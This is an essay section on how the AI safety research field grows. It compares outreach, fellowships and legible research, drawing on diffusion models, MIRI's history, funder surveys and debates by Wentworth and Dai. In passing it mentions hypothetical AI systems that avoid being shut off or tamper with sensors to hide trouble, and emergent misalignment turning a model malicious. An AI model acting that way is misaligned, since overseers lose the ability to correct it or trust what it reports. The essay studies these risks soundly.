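Doubling either the number of contacts or the chance that each contact persuades someone produces nearly four times as many adopters, because each new adopter soon begins to recruit others. This gives no reason to prefer outreach to research in general. A fellowship mostly increases contacts, and a striking result mostly makes each contact more persuasive, so the better choice is whichever is easier to double. Good software or a good textbook also helps by shortening the time to adoption.

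The last row adds the readers whom Bettencourt and colleagues left out. Even ten a year nearly double the total, because they can teach others once they have learned. But the total rises only if these readers can learn alone. Almost no one learned Feynman diagrams that way, though the number may be fairly high for emergent misalignment.

### Other scientific fields

In *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008), the same group later tried the approach on six fields from theoretical physics, medicine and technology. They estimated that people took between 1.4 and 5 years to go from first exposure to publishing.

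| Field | Average time to adoption | People started per adopter per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 5 years | 13.4 |
| Prions and scrapie | 4.5 years | 0.7 |
| Cosmic strings | 4 years | 4.5 |
| Quantum computing | 2.4 years | 3.8 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 2 years | 1.0 |
| H5N1 bird flu | 1.4 years | 1.5 |

The two purely theoretical fields, inflation and cosmic strings, have the highest contact rates, and the two most experimental, prions and nanotubes, have the lowest. The researchers thought this made sense because passing on a pencil-and-paper method is easier than setting up a laboratory. Much AI safety research needs only a computer and open software, so it may spread more like theory.

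One finding counts against the importance of teachers. The model had a term for repeated contact with adopters during the learning period, and in most of the fields the best fit set it at or near zero. Bettencourt and colleagues suggested that persistent contact may not have been essential, or that they had modelled it badly, but they had no person-by-person history of these fields to check against. They concluded that growth came mainly from the arrival of new people who could take up a subject, which depends a good deal on how many students universities admit and what funders pay for.

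Quantum computing gives some support to those who favor research as a way to grow a field. For more than twenty years it attracted interest but hardly grew. It grew quickly in the 1990s, when Peter Shor and Lov Grover found algorithms that would let a quantum computer beat an ordinary one at certain tasks, and experimenters built the first small demonstrations. The number of papers then began to rise faster than the number of authors. Strong results seem to have caused this growth, but the timing doesn't fit perfectly, because the model fitted best when recruitment began in 1990, a few years before Shor's algorithm.

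Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, looked at who writes papers with whom in nine fields. At first, a field's researchers form small, separate clusters. Later the clusters join, and soon nearly everyone is linked through chains of co-authors. The clusters joined at 114 authors in cosmological inflation and 171 in quantum computing, but only at 6,285 in sustainability science, which brings together many specialities. Bettencourt and Kaiser take this change as a sign that researchers now share enough questions and methods to work together.

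In their earlier work, cold fusion was the only field whose authors did not become more densely connected as their number grew. Its founding result had failed to replicate, which suggests that contact between researchers won't build a field on bad results. But good results may also lead people to collaborate, so the networks don't show that more collaboration would make a field grow.

### A summer course on viruses that infect bacteria

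The phage group, which helped found molecular biology, combined research and teaching from early on. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. They are cheap to grow and multiply in under an hour, and researchers can count them by the clear spots they leave on a plate of bacteria. Max Delbrück, a physicist who had moved into biology, and Salvador Luria, a microbiologist, began working together on phages in the early 1940s. Alfred Hershey soon joined them.

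In 1943 Luria and Delbrück published an experiment on how bacteria become resistant to a virus. They grew many separate cultures, exposed each to the virus and counted the survivors. If the virus caused the resistance, every culture should have had a similar number of survivors. If resistance came from random mutations before the virus arrived, most cultures should have had few survivors, but a culture with an early mutation should have had a great many, because the mutant had more time to multiply. They found the second pattern. A physicist with no training in biology could follow the argument and see how to ask other questions about genes in the same way.

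Delbrück taught people directly instead of relying on them to learn from reading alone. In 1944 he persuaded colleagues to concentrate on the same seven phages and the same strain of bacteria so they could compare results. In 1945 he started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island, where students learned the techniques by doing the experiments. The course ran for about 25 years. The physicists Leo Szilard and Seymour Benzer took it in the late 1940s and went on to do important work in biology. Delbrück, Luria and Hershey shared a Nobel Prize in 1969.

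The course would have had little to teach without the research, and it probably helped the research reach more physicists. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger's popular book *What Is Life?* (1944) also helped. It described some of Delbrück's early ideas about genes and turned Benzer, among others, towards biology. The phage group is therefore a good precedent for combining excellent research with teaching, but it is weak evidence of what either would have achieved alone.

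### What it costs to move an established scientist

Delbrück's recruits were willing to leave physics, but most established scientists stay close to what they already know. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers measured how much money it takes to get them to change topics. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes sets aside funds for a particular topic and invites applications. Myers used software to score how closely each invitation matched scientists' earlier papers, then compared who applied with the money offered.

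Scientists cared far more about the match than the money. Getting them to shift topic by one standard deviation on the similarity scale, a fairly small change, took about a fourfold increase in expected funding. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), which reprints the abstract of an earlier version, puts the increase at $1 million a year.

In an example from the paper's online appendix, Myers imagines a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a very similar next project. Testing a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, again in monkeys, would be one standard deviation further away, which is still a small move. The scientist would need roughly four times as much expected grant money to find that project as attractive as the dengue one.

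Scientists' interest in a topic also falls steeply as the topic gets further from their own work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of being among the closest 1% of scientists to a topic was about 100 times as large as that of being at the 80th percentile. A research agenda may therefore appeal strongly to a few people whose work is already close to it and hardly at all to everyone else. This is a good reason to write a separate agenda for each discipline, as AISI did.

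The dollar figure probably exaggerates the cost of moving someone into AI safety. A piece of biomedical laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000, while a machine learning researcher can often change topic without buying anything. But Myers also attributes the cost to specialised knowledge and to scientists' preferences about what they work on, which matter in computer science too. Myers also found that the scientists who applied for targeted grants were more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

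All this suggests that a young field should recruit mainly students, since Feynman diagrams spread mainly through them. Students who change subject are also at a disadvantage, but it seems small. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examines applications to every doctoral programme at one large American university between 2013 and 2023. Applicants from another discipline were 1.3 percentage points less likely to get in than others with similar grades and test scores. For a physics student who wants to work on AI safety, the lack of a supervisor would probably be a bigger obstacle.

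### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In AI safety, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned from building a movement to doing research. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 under another name. From about 2006 to 2012, it put most of its effort into building communities of people who cared about existential risk and clear thinking, including the one around the forum LessWrong. It also ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. By early 2013, it had handed over the conference and its rationality training to other organisations. It then cut back its public outreach and concentrated on the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its name at the time for what people now call alignment.

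In a plan that resembled the case for legible research, MIRI (2013) hoped to turn philosophical questions about safe AI into precise mathematical problems, as Claude Shannon had done for information and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had done for rational choice. One of its examples was the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an AI system is designing a successor that will act only when it can prove that the action is safe. The first system must trust the successor's proofs. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent mathematical system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so the first system can't fully trust a successor that reasons the same way.

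MIRI's best-known result is "Logical Induction", a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so it can't describe someone who is 10% sure that a distant digit of pi is a seven. "Logical Induction" presents an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. The algorithm treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market. The central requirement is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The paper proves that many desirable properties follow from this requirement. For example, the algorithm gives high probability to true statements of a recognisable kind long before anyone proves them one by one.

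In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed its logical induction result very favourably. Some academics have built on the result, including Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, who published a related theory with MIRI's Abram Demski in 2023. Despite this recognition, few people seem to have entered the field through logical induction. There appears to be no count of them, but nothing comparable to the interpretability workshops developed around it.

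MIRI gave up mass outreach but still relied on teaching and persuading people one at a time. Even in its first year as a research organisation, it planned to review its outreach to specific researchers separately from its outreach to the general public. Its staff often arrived through personal contact. Nate Soares, a co-author of "Logical Induction", was a Google engineer when he attended a MIRI workshop in 2013. He joined a few months later and went on to run the institute.

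There are several possible reasons why so few people followed:

- **Poor legibility.** The full paper is well over a hundred pages long and needs a good deal of logic and probability theory. A mathematician could check the theorems and still not see how they would make an AI system safer.
- **No academic credit.** MIRI put out much of its work as technical reports, and few departments were hiring people to study idealised reasoners. A short version of "Logical Induction" did appear at an academic conference in 2017.
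- **Wrong timing.** The paper came out when ambitious students were rushing into deep learning. The mathematics had no direct use for the neural networks they wanted to study.
- **No easy first experiment.** The algorithm is far too slow to run on any real problem, so a beginner couldn't test a variation on it and learn from the result.
- **Too few teachers.** MIRI had only a handful of researchers and no doctoral students of its own.

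The most likely reason logical induction spread slowly seems to be that it had few teachers and offered newcomers neither a game with clear rules nor a graph to reproduce. In interpretability and in ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge, a newcomer could try something in the first week and find out whether it worked. A lack of academic credit can't be the whole explanation, because interpretability had the same problem in its early years and still grew. The abstractness of the work can't be the whole explanation either, because ARC's contest was also theoretical and still drew plenty of proposals, though it offered prize money.

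MIRI then made its work harder to follow. In 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, partly because it feared speeding up dangerous AI, and two years later it reported that this research had largely failed. In 2023 MIRI wrote that technical research was "no longer our top priority", at least for the foreseeable future. It has since concentrated on policy and public communication, returning to a public audience after about ten years, because it thinks alignment research is very unlikely to succeed in time. That reason doesn't show that MIRI thought research was a poor way to recruit. But anyone who cites MIRI as a model of growth through research has to explain why it attracted so few people.

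### Whether slow growth protects quality

Defenders of the research-first approach can reply that slow growth has advantages. Someone who works through a hard paper without being pushed has shown ability and persistence, and a small group can agree on standards before many others join. The phage group agreed early to study the same seven viruses, whereas most of the quick follow-ups to the emergent misalignment paper copied its weak measure.

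This is a reasonable argument, but difficulty is a crude filter. The student in Pennsylvania had to give up on Feynman diagrams because of where they were studying, not for lack of talent. Slow growth can also leave a field with too few outsiders to notice that it is heading in the wrong direction. MIRI worked on its programme for years with little criticism from outsiders who understood the details.

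A fellowship that accepts few people and trains them closely can also grow the field slowly and keep standards high, so the argument supports papers less than it might seem to. The fellowship's mentors can also correct mistakes that a paper's readers would repeat. The time available matters too. If newcomers need between one and a half and five years before they publish, as in the six fields that Bettencourt and colleagues modelled, a researcher who expects very powerful AI within three years has time to train one generation of students, and perhaps not all of them.

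## What people in the field say brought them in

People who have joined AI safety mostly credit other people when they explain how they got there, naming student groups, conferences and career advisers far more often than papers. This is what we would expect if newcomers usually need teachers. But people don't always know why they chose a career, and most of the surveys come from organisations that run or pay for the programmes they ask about.

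### The Coefficient Giving surveys

In 2023 Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who worked on preventing global catastrophes or seemed likely to. They included staff at AI companies and at technical and policy organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers. One question asked them to list the four influences that had mattered most to their careers. It offered no options, so people could write "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". Asya Bergal, whose team ran the survey, published the most common answers in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. They include:

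| Influence | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
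| MATS | 6 | 2% |

In all, 60% of respondents listed at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding.

No technical paper appears in the published table, although *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had been out for seven years. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that papers are the best way to recruit people, but the way Coefficient Giving sorted the answers weakens it. The table combines all university groups into one category, with 25%, but has no such category for technical papers. Its smallest entries have five mentions, so if 30 respondents had each named a different paper, papers would have influenced 9% of the sample without appearing in the table. Nothing suggests that this happened, and Bergal can't share the individual answers. Coefficient Giving could settle the question by counting how many people named any paper.

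Buck Shlegeris offered Redwood Research as the example of growing the field through research. Redwood got nine mentions. Seven were for its bootcamps, one of which taught mechanistic interpretability.

Bergal warns that the sample may be skewed. Coefficient Giving found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do field-building themselves. People who read papers alone and then got a job are harder to find than former fellows, because nobody keeps a list of them as a fellowship can of its alumni. Respondents also knew that the survey came from the funder of many of these programmes, which may have brought those programmes to mind. The survey covered global catastrophic risks in general, so some respondents presumably worked on pandemics or on growing the effective altruism movement, where a machine learning paper would hardly have mattered.

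The answers also mostly describe influences from 2020 to 2022, and Bergal advises against treating them as current. Only six people named MATS, which began in 2021, but that count is a poor measure of its importance today. The survey was too early to include most of the students who took up interpretability after Neel Nanda published his list of problems at the end of 2022, or anyone attracted by work on emergent misalignment.

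Survey results like these depend on who is asked. 80,000 Hours reports that 61% of the users it surveyed in 2022 named it as the effective altruism resource that had most influenced their careers. A year later, only 20% of Coefficient Giving's respondents put it in their top four. The questions were different, but the main reason for the gap is surely that 80,000 Hours surveyed its own users. A poll at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop might put Chris Olah's papers at the top for the same reason.

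Answers also depend on whether respondents see a list of possible influences. Eli Rose ran a similar survey of 217 people for the same funder in 2020, when it was still called Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when respondents saw a list of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places, but 13th or 15th when they wrote down influences from memory. Of 50 respondents Rose looked at closely, about a fifth had named one item as a top influence, then preferred a different one once they saw the list. The 2023 figures come from a question without a list, so they avoid most of this effect.

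The 2020 respondents gave roughly 40% of the credit to organisations, 30% to direct contact with particular people, 15% to books and other writing, and 10% to groups and forums, counting only the influences that Rose could categorise. This fits the view that ideas spread mostly from person to person, though the writing of a few people, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky, seems to have mattered as much as whole organisations.

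Rose points out that the survey mainly records success stories. A student who went to one meeting, disliked it and took a job in finance never received the questionnaire, and neither did one who read a paper on alignment and found it dull. Nobody can tell from surveys of entrants which happens more often.

### Books, essays and fan fiction

The six authors in the 2023 table received 101 mentions in total, more than the university groups did. Each respondent could name several authors, so this isn't a count of people. Whether these mentions support research or outreach depends on what kind of writing the six authors produced.

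Bergal counts it as capacity-building, under the heading "content", alongside blogs and videos. Someone who favours growing the field through research could reply that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice* came out of years of academic research at Oxford, and that the field would have had little to popularise without such work.

Both have a point, because the category mixes different kinds of work. Yudkowsky's writing includes technical work at MIRI, a long series of essays on clear thinking, and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction that several people mention when explaining how they got into AI safety. The fan fiction isn't research by any sensible definition. Singer is best known for arguments about poverty and animals, which may persuade a reader to choose a career for the good it does but don't offer an AI problem to work on.

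*Superintelligence* is the hardest case to classify. It makes original arguments that other researchers took up and disputed, so it seems wrong to call it mere publicity. But a machine learning student can't judge its success as they would an experiment's, and it doesn't show them what to try next. That makes it a poor example of legible research, however good it is. Books like this gave people a reason to care about AI risk, and they are best counted separately from both papers and programmes, in which case Yudkowsky's 11% supports neither side.

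Treating them as evidence for outreach would also mislead anyone deciding what to do next. Bergal notes that the success of content is very uneven, so most people who write something should expect few readers. Hardly anyone who starts a book should expect it to do as well as Bostrom's. Bergal also notes that a course or event can do a fair amount of good without being exceptional, and someone who starts a student group can reasonably hope to match the average one.

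### How Neel Nanda got into interpretability

Nanda mentions no interpretability paper in his own account of how he got into the field, which Bergal printed with her survey results.

At 14 he read the Harry Potter fan fiction, which led him to LessWrong and effective altruism. At 17 or 18 he went to ESPR, a summer camp where he picked up ideas about ambition and clear thinking and met people from the community. At Cambridge he made friends in the effective altruism group and started to feel he might act on these ideas in his career. But he still expected to go into finance, and AI safety seemed "kind of weird and vague" to him.

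In his second year he had a careers call with 80,000 Hours. He came away thinking he had been too much of a perfectionist and could find out about AI safety without committing to it for life. The call also put him in touch with people who did the work, some of whom ran experiments at AI companies. This gave him "a much crisper sense of what this could actually look like". He already knew a few of these people but had never thought to ask them.

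He graduated in 2020 and nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but decided to spend a year on three AI safety internships instead. He thinks the first, on theory, was "kind of useless" in its impact. The second, at DeepMind, taught him real skills and made AI safety feel like an actual career. He did the third remotely with an eight-hour time difference, and thinks it was a bit of a mess. Then Anthropic offered him a job. Olah mentored him there, and he found that interpretability suited him very well. After that, it was "pretty overdetermined" that he would stay in the field.

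A survey would fairly record most of Nanda's story as outreach, since he might well be a trader without the camp, the student group and the careers call. But it would probably miss two points where research mattered. The call worked partly because he could talk to people doing experiments, and they could describe their work clearly because somebody had already figured out which experiments were worth doing. He stayed because he found a good mentor with a good problem. Olah could offer him that problem because he had spent years developing a way to study neural networks from the inside.

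When people list their influences, they tend to name the place where they met an idea rather than the research behind it. Ryan Kidd, who now directs MATS, told Bergal that an early MATS reading group had introduced him to the ideas of the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth. In a survey, that would most likely count as the influence of MATS. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, went to Redwood's interpretability bootcamp because students in the Harvard AI safety group kept pushing him to apply for things. He rightly gives the group a lot of the credit, but the bootcamp also depended on earlier interpretability research.

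People's accounts of what brought them in can also leave out outreach. In Marius Hobbhahn's first week at university, in 2015, someone handed him a copy of *Superintelligence*. If he had written only the title on a questionnaire, nobody would have known that someone gave him the book. Before he started Apollo Research, he began a doctorate in machine learning, received a personal grant, and then paused the doctorate to join MATS in early 2023. He told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

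Bergal printed nine of these accounts and says she cherry-picked them to some extent. None of the nine people says that reading a technical paper brought them in. Several describe chance events that no funder could plan. Adam Kaufman thinks talking to Shlegeris in a hot tub at a student retreat probably got him his job at Redwood. Others doubt that an influence made much difference in the end. Catherine Brewer, who makes grants in AI governance, guesses that friends at Oxford led her to take AI safety seriously perhaps six months earlier than she otherwise would have, although that led to a summer fellowship and then to a career.

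A better survey would ask anyone who named a programme what it had them read or work on, and whether they would have stayed if the work had been dull. The answers wouldn't prove that research brought them in, but they would give respondents a chance to mention it.

### Newer surveys

Nobody seems to have asked a broad group of entrants the same open question since 2023. Newer surveys are narrower and mostly cover what helped people who were already interested get a job.

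MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 alumni named research or technical skill, the most common answer. A stronger CV was named by 30, professional connections by 24 and a reference from their mentor by 21. These last three are mainly about becoming known and trusted, and together they got more than twice as many mentions as skill did. Someone can learn a lot of the skill of interpretability from papers and free software, but they need a person who knows their work to give them a reference.

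The alumni who replied were probably more engaged and more successful than those who didn't, and MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its effect. The results are also poor evidence about what first brought people into the field, because everyone in the sample was already interested enough to apply.

Employers also recommend training programmes. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) reports what 38 leaders of AI safety organisations wanted in new staff. When the leaders suggested ways to build skills, the programmes they mentioned most were BlueDot's courses, then the Talos Fellowship, which is for people going into AI policy, and then MATS. The leaders were advising people who had already decided to look for a job in the field, so their answers don't show that courses are better than papers at bringing people in.

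### Talking to researchers who had not joined

Surveys of people who joined the field leave out everyone who heard the arguments and did not. Vael Gates's interviews partly fill that gap. In February and March 2022, Gates talked to 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. Gates asked when they expected very advanced AI and what they thought of two arguments for worrying about it: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have reason to avoid being shut off.

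When Gates contacted the researchers again five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. That is a lot for a single conversation, but there was no comparison group, and people may have given generous answers to an interviewer they liked. The follow-up took place before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT can't explain the results.

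Far fewer people were ready to switch fields. Of the 55 researchers who answered a question about whether they would work on alignment themselves, 13 were potentially interested. Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments, so the share among all 97 was probably lower. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or need a more specific research question or some incentive. Some of those who weren't interested said they would have to see examples of the risks in current systems.

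These answers are good evidence for the value of legible research, even though they come from outreach. Gates could get researchers to take the problem seriously in one conversation, but many of them then had no project that suited their skills. The sceptics who wanted to see the problem in a current system were asking for something like emergent misalignment, three years before that result was published.

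Hobbhahn (2022) came to similar conclusions in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*. During his master's degree and doctorate in Germany, he had between 100 and 200 conversations about AI safety, mostly with doctoral students, in his own lab and at poster sessions at meetings of European machine learning researchers. Most people were more open to the subject than he had expected. They were more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see inside a neural network, and took him less seriously when he began with human extinction. The few professors he spoke to were the quickest to dismiss the subject.

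When Marius sent doctoral students or postdocs a blog post after a conversation, they tended not to take it seriously, but they did take papers seriously, even ones that hadn't been peer-reviewed. Two of the three pieces he found most useful to send were papers, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. The third, *AGI Safety from First Principles*, was an exception, since it was on the Alignment Forum. A student who first heard about the subject from Marius would probably have listed the conversation as a top influence in Coefficient Giving's survey, and not the paper that stopped them from dismissing it.

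Still, Hobbhahn found that people rarely changed what they did, even when they agreed that the problem was serious and knew how they could contribute. Many were keener to describe their existing topic as safety research than to change it. He thought this was understandable, since they had to publish to stay in academia and working on safety was a risk. Concrete suggestions close to their current work helped most. For example, he might suggest that someone in reinforcement learning study how to design rewards. A research agenda serves much the same purpose, but he could fit his suggestions to each person.

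He knows of people who got into AI safety because of these conversations, though he doesn't say how many. In a comment about a year later, when he was talking more to lawmakers and journalists, he guessed that fewer than one in ten spread the message or meaningfully changed what they did.

Arkose, a non-profit that tried to do this on a larger scale, held calls averaging 37 minutes with 311 experienced machine learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. According to *Arkose is Closing*, 78% of those who gave feedback said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% gave feedback, and they did so straight after the call. If the calls did nothing for everyone else, the figure drops to about 41%, which would still be impressive if the effect lasted.

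But the people on Arkose's calls were unusually willing to listen. More than half of the calls came from emails to researchers with papers at leading conferences, and only 2.3% of the people Arkose wrote to replied. Arkose also relied on other people's research. It used the calls to match each person's expertise with open research directions, and kept a list of the best AI safety papers for them to read. Arkose closed because it couldn't raise enough money. Funders gave it little or no explanation, so the closure isn't good evidence that the calls didn't work.

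### What changed Bengio's and Hinton's minds

Hobbhahn had noticed that the senior academics who took AI safety seriously were mostly those who expected AI to transform the world soon. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two best-known converts, fit that pattern. They shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and both began to warn the public about AI in 2023. Neither credits a paper on AI safety, a course or a group with changing his mind.

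Bengio already knew the arguments from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which he read before it came out in 2019, as he explains in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He understood the argument about losing control of AI and became more aware of the risk, but he still believed that AI research was on a good course. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his lab were too incompetent for him to feel threatened. He thought it was good that some people studied safety, and he continued his own work.

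When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures, and he found some. But within a month or two he was more and more impressed by how well it handled language, and GPT-4 was clearly better at reasoning. He told WNYC Studios that most AI researchers had not expected that level of ability for another 10 or 20 years. He changed his own estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He started to read more about AI safety only after that, and he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

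Hinton's reasons were also about what AI could do. He told Lazarus in an interview for *The Spectator* that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat" until Google's language model PaLM explained why a joke was funny. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton had also long thought computer models were less powerful than brains, but had changed his mind. He was now worried because many copies of one model can run at once and share whatever any of them learns, while a person who has learned quantum mechanics needs a long and painful process to pass it on.

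PaLM and GPT-4 were impressive pieces of research, and anyone could judge PaLM's explanation of a joke. But their developers were trying to make AI more capable. If progress in AI persuades senior scientists to work on AI safety, that counts equally against crediting safety papers and crediting fellowships.

Neither man is a typical entrant. Both were too famous for a change of subject to hurt their careers, and Hinton has mostly warned people about the danger rather than taken up safety research. An ordinary academic frightened by a chatbot would still face the career risk that Hobbhahn described.

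Bengio did take up safety research, but he needed an idea to work on to do so. He told Fortune (2026) that in early 2023 he felt "desperate", with "no notion of how we could fix the problem". He has since founded LawZero to pursue one possible fix, and by January 2026 he had become more optimistic.

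## Which people legible research attracts, and to what work

Bengio chose his own problem when he turned to safety, but most newcomers take theirs from the papers they have read or from whichever mentor accepts them. If the field recruits through its most legible research, many new people will therefore work on the same problems as that research. If those problems matter little to the safety of very powerful AI, good papers could lead many able people to work on the wrong things.

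### How a field might drift towards easy problems

The alignment researcher John Wentworth believes that most safety researchers already choose problems because they are easy, not because humanity's survival might depend on them. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, posted in December 2024, he compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. The post is about how he thinks this came about. It takes the claim itself as given and links to arguments for it.

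Wentworth imagines two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who enter the field through a programme such as MATS. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report honestly what it knows. She learns why it is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that people can judge their answers, and gets some small results. Wentworth thinks Bob has done nothing about any problem that survival is likely to depend on, but Bob has results to show, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Funders can easily see that he is producing work but can hardly measure how much it reduces the risk.

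Some invented numbers illustrate how strong this selection could be. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between an easy problem and a hard one, and each year 80% of the people on the easy problem continue, compared with 30% of those on the hard one. After two years, 32 people are left on the easy problem and four or five on the hard one, although nobody decided that the easy one mattered more. The people who stay also write most of the papers, so if newcomers choose their problems from papers, most of the next 100 will start on the easy one.

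Wentworth points out that this selection would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on, so the argument describes how a field could go wrong but doesn't show that AI safety has.

Wentworth adds a second, psychological mechanism. Carol, another imaginary newcomer, notices that an AI that tampers with its sensors could hide every sign of trouble. She briefly wonders how to solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all, sees nowhere to start, and turns back to something easier. Then she justifies this, for example by saying that the easier version will make useful progress on the margin. Wentworth thinks arguing with her justification is pointless, because she will find another.

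He proposes recruiting different people. He blames effective altruism student clubs for supplying ordinary science undergraduates, and says that seeing how to approach the hard problems takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc. He would also like people with that skill to form a community mostly separate from the current field.

### What Wentworth's readers replied

His account of where recruits come from seems to be out of date, at least for MATS. According to one reply, only about 20% of the fellows in the previous four or so MATS programmes had been undergraduates. Applicants in the latest round had come mainly through personal recommendations, followed by posts on X, the AI Safety Fundamentals courses, LessWrong, 80,000 Hours and, last, AI safety student groups. But the selection argument still applies to anyone whose next grant depends on visible results. A junior researcher confirmed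 this from experience, writing that nearly everyone at that stage has reason to "paper grind" for too long. This researcher had stopped doing so, but later than they would have without short grants that required visible progress.

A more serious objection is that theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones. Paul Christiano once listed 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of them. Most people's views must therefore be wrong, and someone who refuses to be distracted by easy problems may spend ten years on an irrelevant problem. The reader who made this point guessed that such stubbornness had harmed alignment research about as much as choosing problems because they are easy. MIRI's experience fits that guess fairly well.

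Another reader compared Wentworth to the language researchers who used to dismiss neural networks as shallow pattern-matching. Those researchers were sure that surface progress was not progress on real understanding, and neural networks overtook them. Wentworth answered that he doesn't mind a field in which 90% of the work is bad, as long as the bad work isn't also the most popular. The reader replied that popularity had been a poor guide in AI too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed the paper showing that language models improve predictably with size. Wentworth then conceded that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the world had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

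The most useful reply on recruitment came from a doctoral student in physics who had read LessWrong for years, believed that AI was going to kill everyone, and had a record of learning unfamiliar technical subjects. This is the sort of person Wentworth wants. But the student had no concrete ideas to pursue and only one lead, MATS, which the student said "sounds like a great way to end up doing streetlight research". One person advised thinking about minds and AI from scratch and looking at the existing field as if studying aliens. Others said to do MATS anyway.

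Hard problems may need physicists, but even willing and able physicists couldn't start on them while they remain illegible. Wentworth's argument is therefore a good reason to be careful about which problems researchers make legible, but a weak reason to leave the hard ones as they are.

### Problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, raises a different worry about popular problems in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are then unlikely to release a system, or allow its release, while the problem is visibly unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may release a system without noticing it.

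Suppose a company can see problem A but has never heard of problem B. If researchers solve A two years early, the company releases its system two years early, while B is still unsolved, and anyone working on B has lost two years. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing catastrophe. He thought of the argument while trying to work out why he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic, where Carlsmith would help design the character of its model Claude (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Dai had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field, but he realised he wanted more people working on problems that nobody in charge could see.

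Dai thinks that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, and better than working on it directly while leaders still can't see it. By that standard, the first paper on emergent misalignment was probably very valuable, because it showed companies that a little training on bad code could turn a model malicious. The dozens of papers that followed would be much less valuable. Dai says in the comments that work on a problem can go from good to harmful once the problem becomes legible, if others remain hidden, and that people should then change direction. This makes it awkward to recruit through striking results, because they attract newcomers to a problem just when Dai would want them to work on something else.

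The argument depends on leaders stopping when they see an unsolved problem, and several readers doubted that they would. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself MechaHitler. If leaders would go ahead anyway, solving a legible problem doesn't bring the release forward, and it makes the released system safer. Dai answered that the argument still holds for whichever problems would delay a release. That makes the argument much narrower, because his examples of such problems include a model helping with terrorism or saying it wants humanity to go extinct, and most alignment research is about neither.

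Readers also complained that Dai gave no examples of illegible problems. He said he had left them out on purpose, because people would fail to understand them or decide they weren't real. He then listed some in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, including whether AI systems will be good enough at philosophy to help with safety research, and how power might concentrate once AI systems can coordinate far better than people do. Agreeing with the list would not necessarily give a student an experiment to run.

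One commenter feared that the legible problems might mostly be the important ones, in which case Dai would be drawing scarce talent away from urgent work towards "fruitless navel-gazing". At least one reader, who had spent some time the month before thinking about AI-related chemical, biological and nuclear threats, cared slightly less about protecting against them after reading the essay. An essay can redirect researchers, as a research result can, but it provides even less evidence of whether the new direction is better.

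### Ten years of adversarial examples

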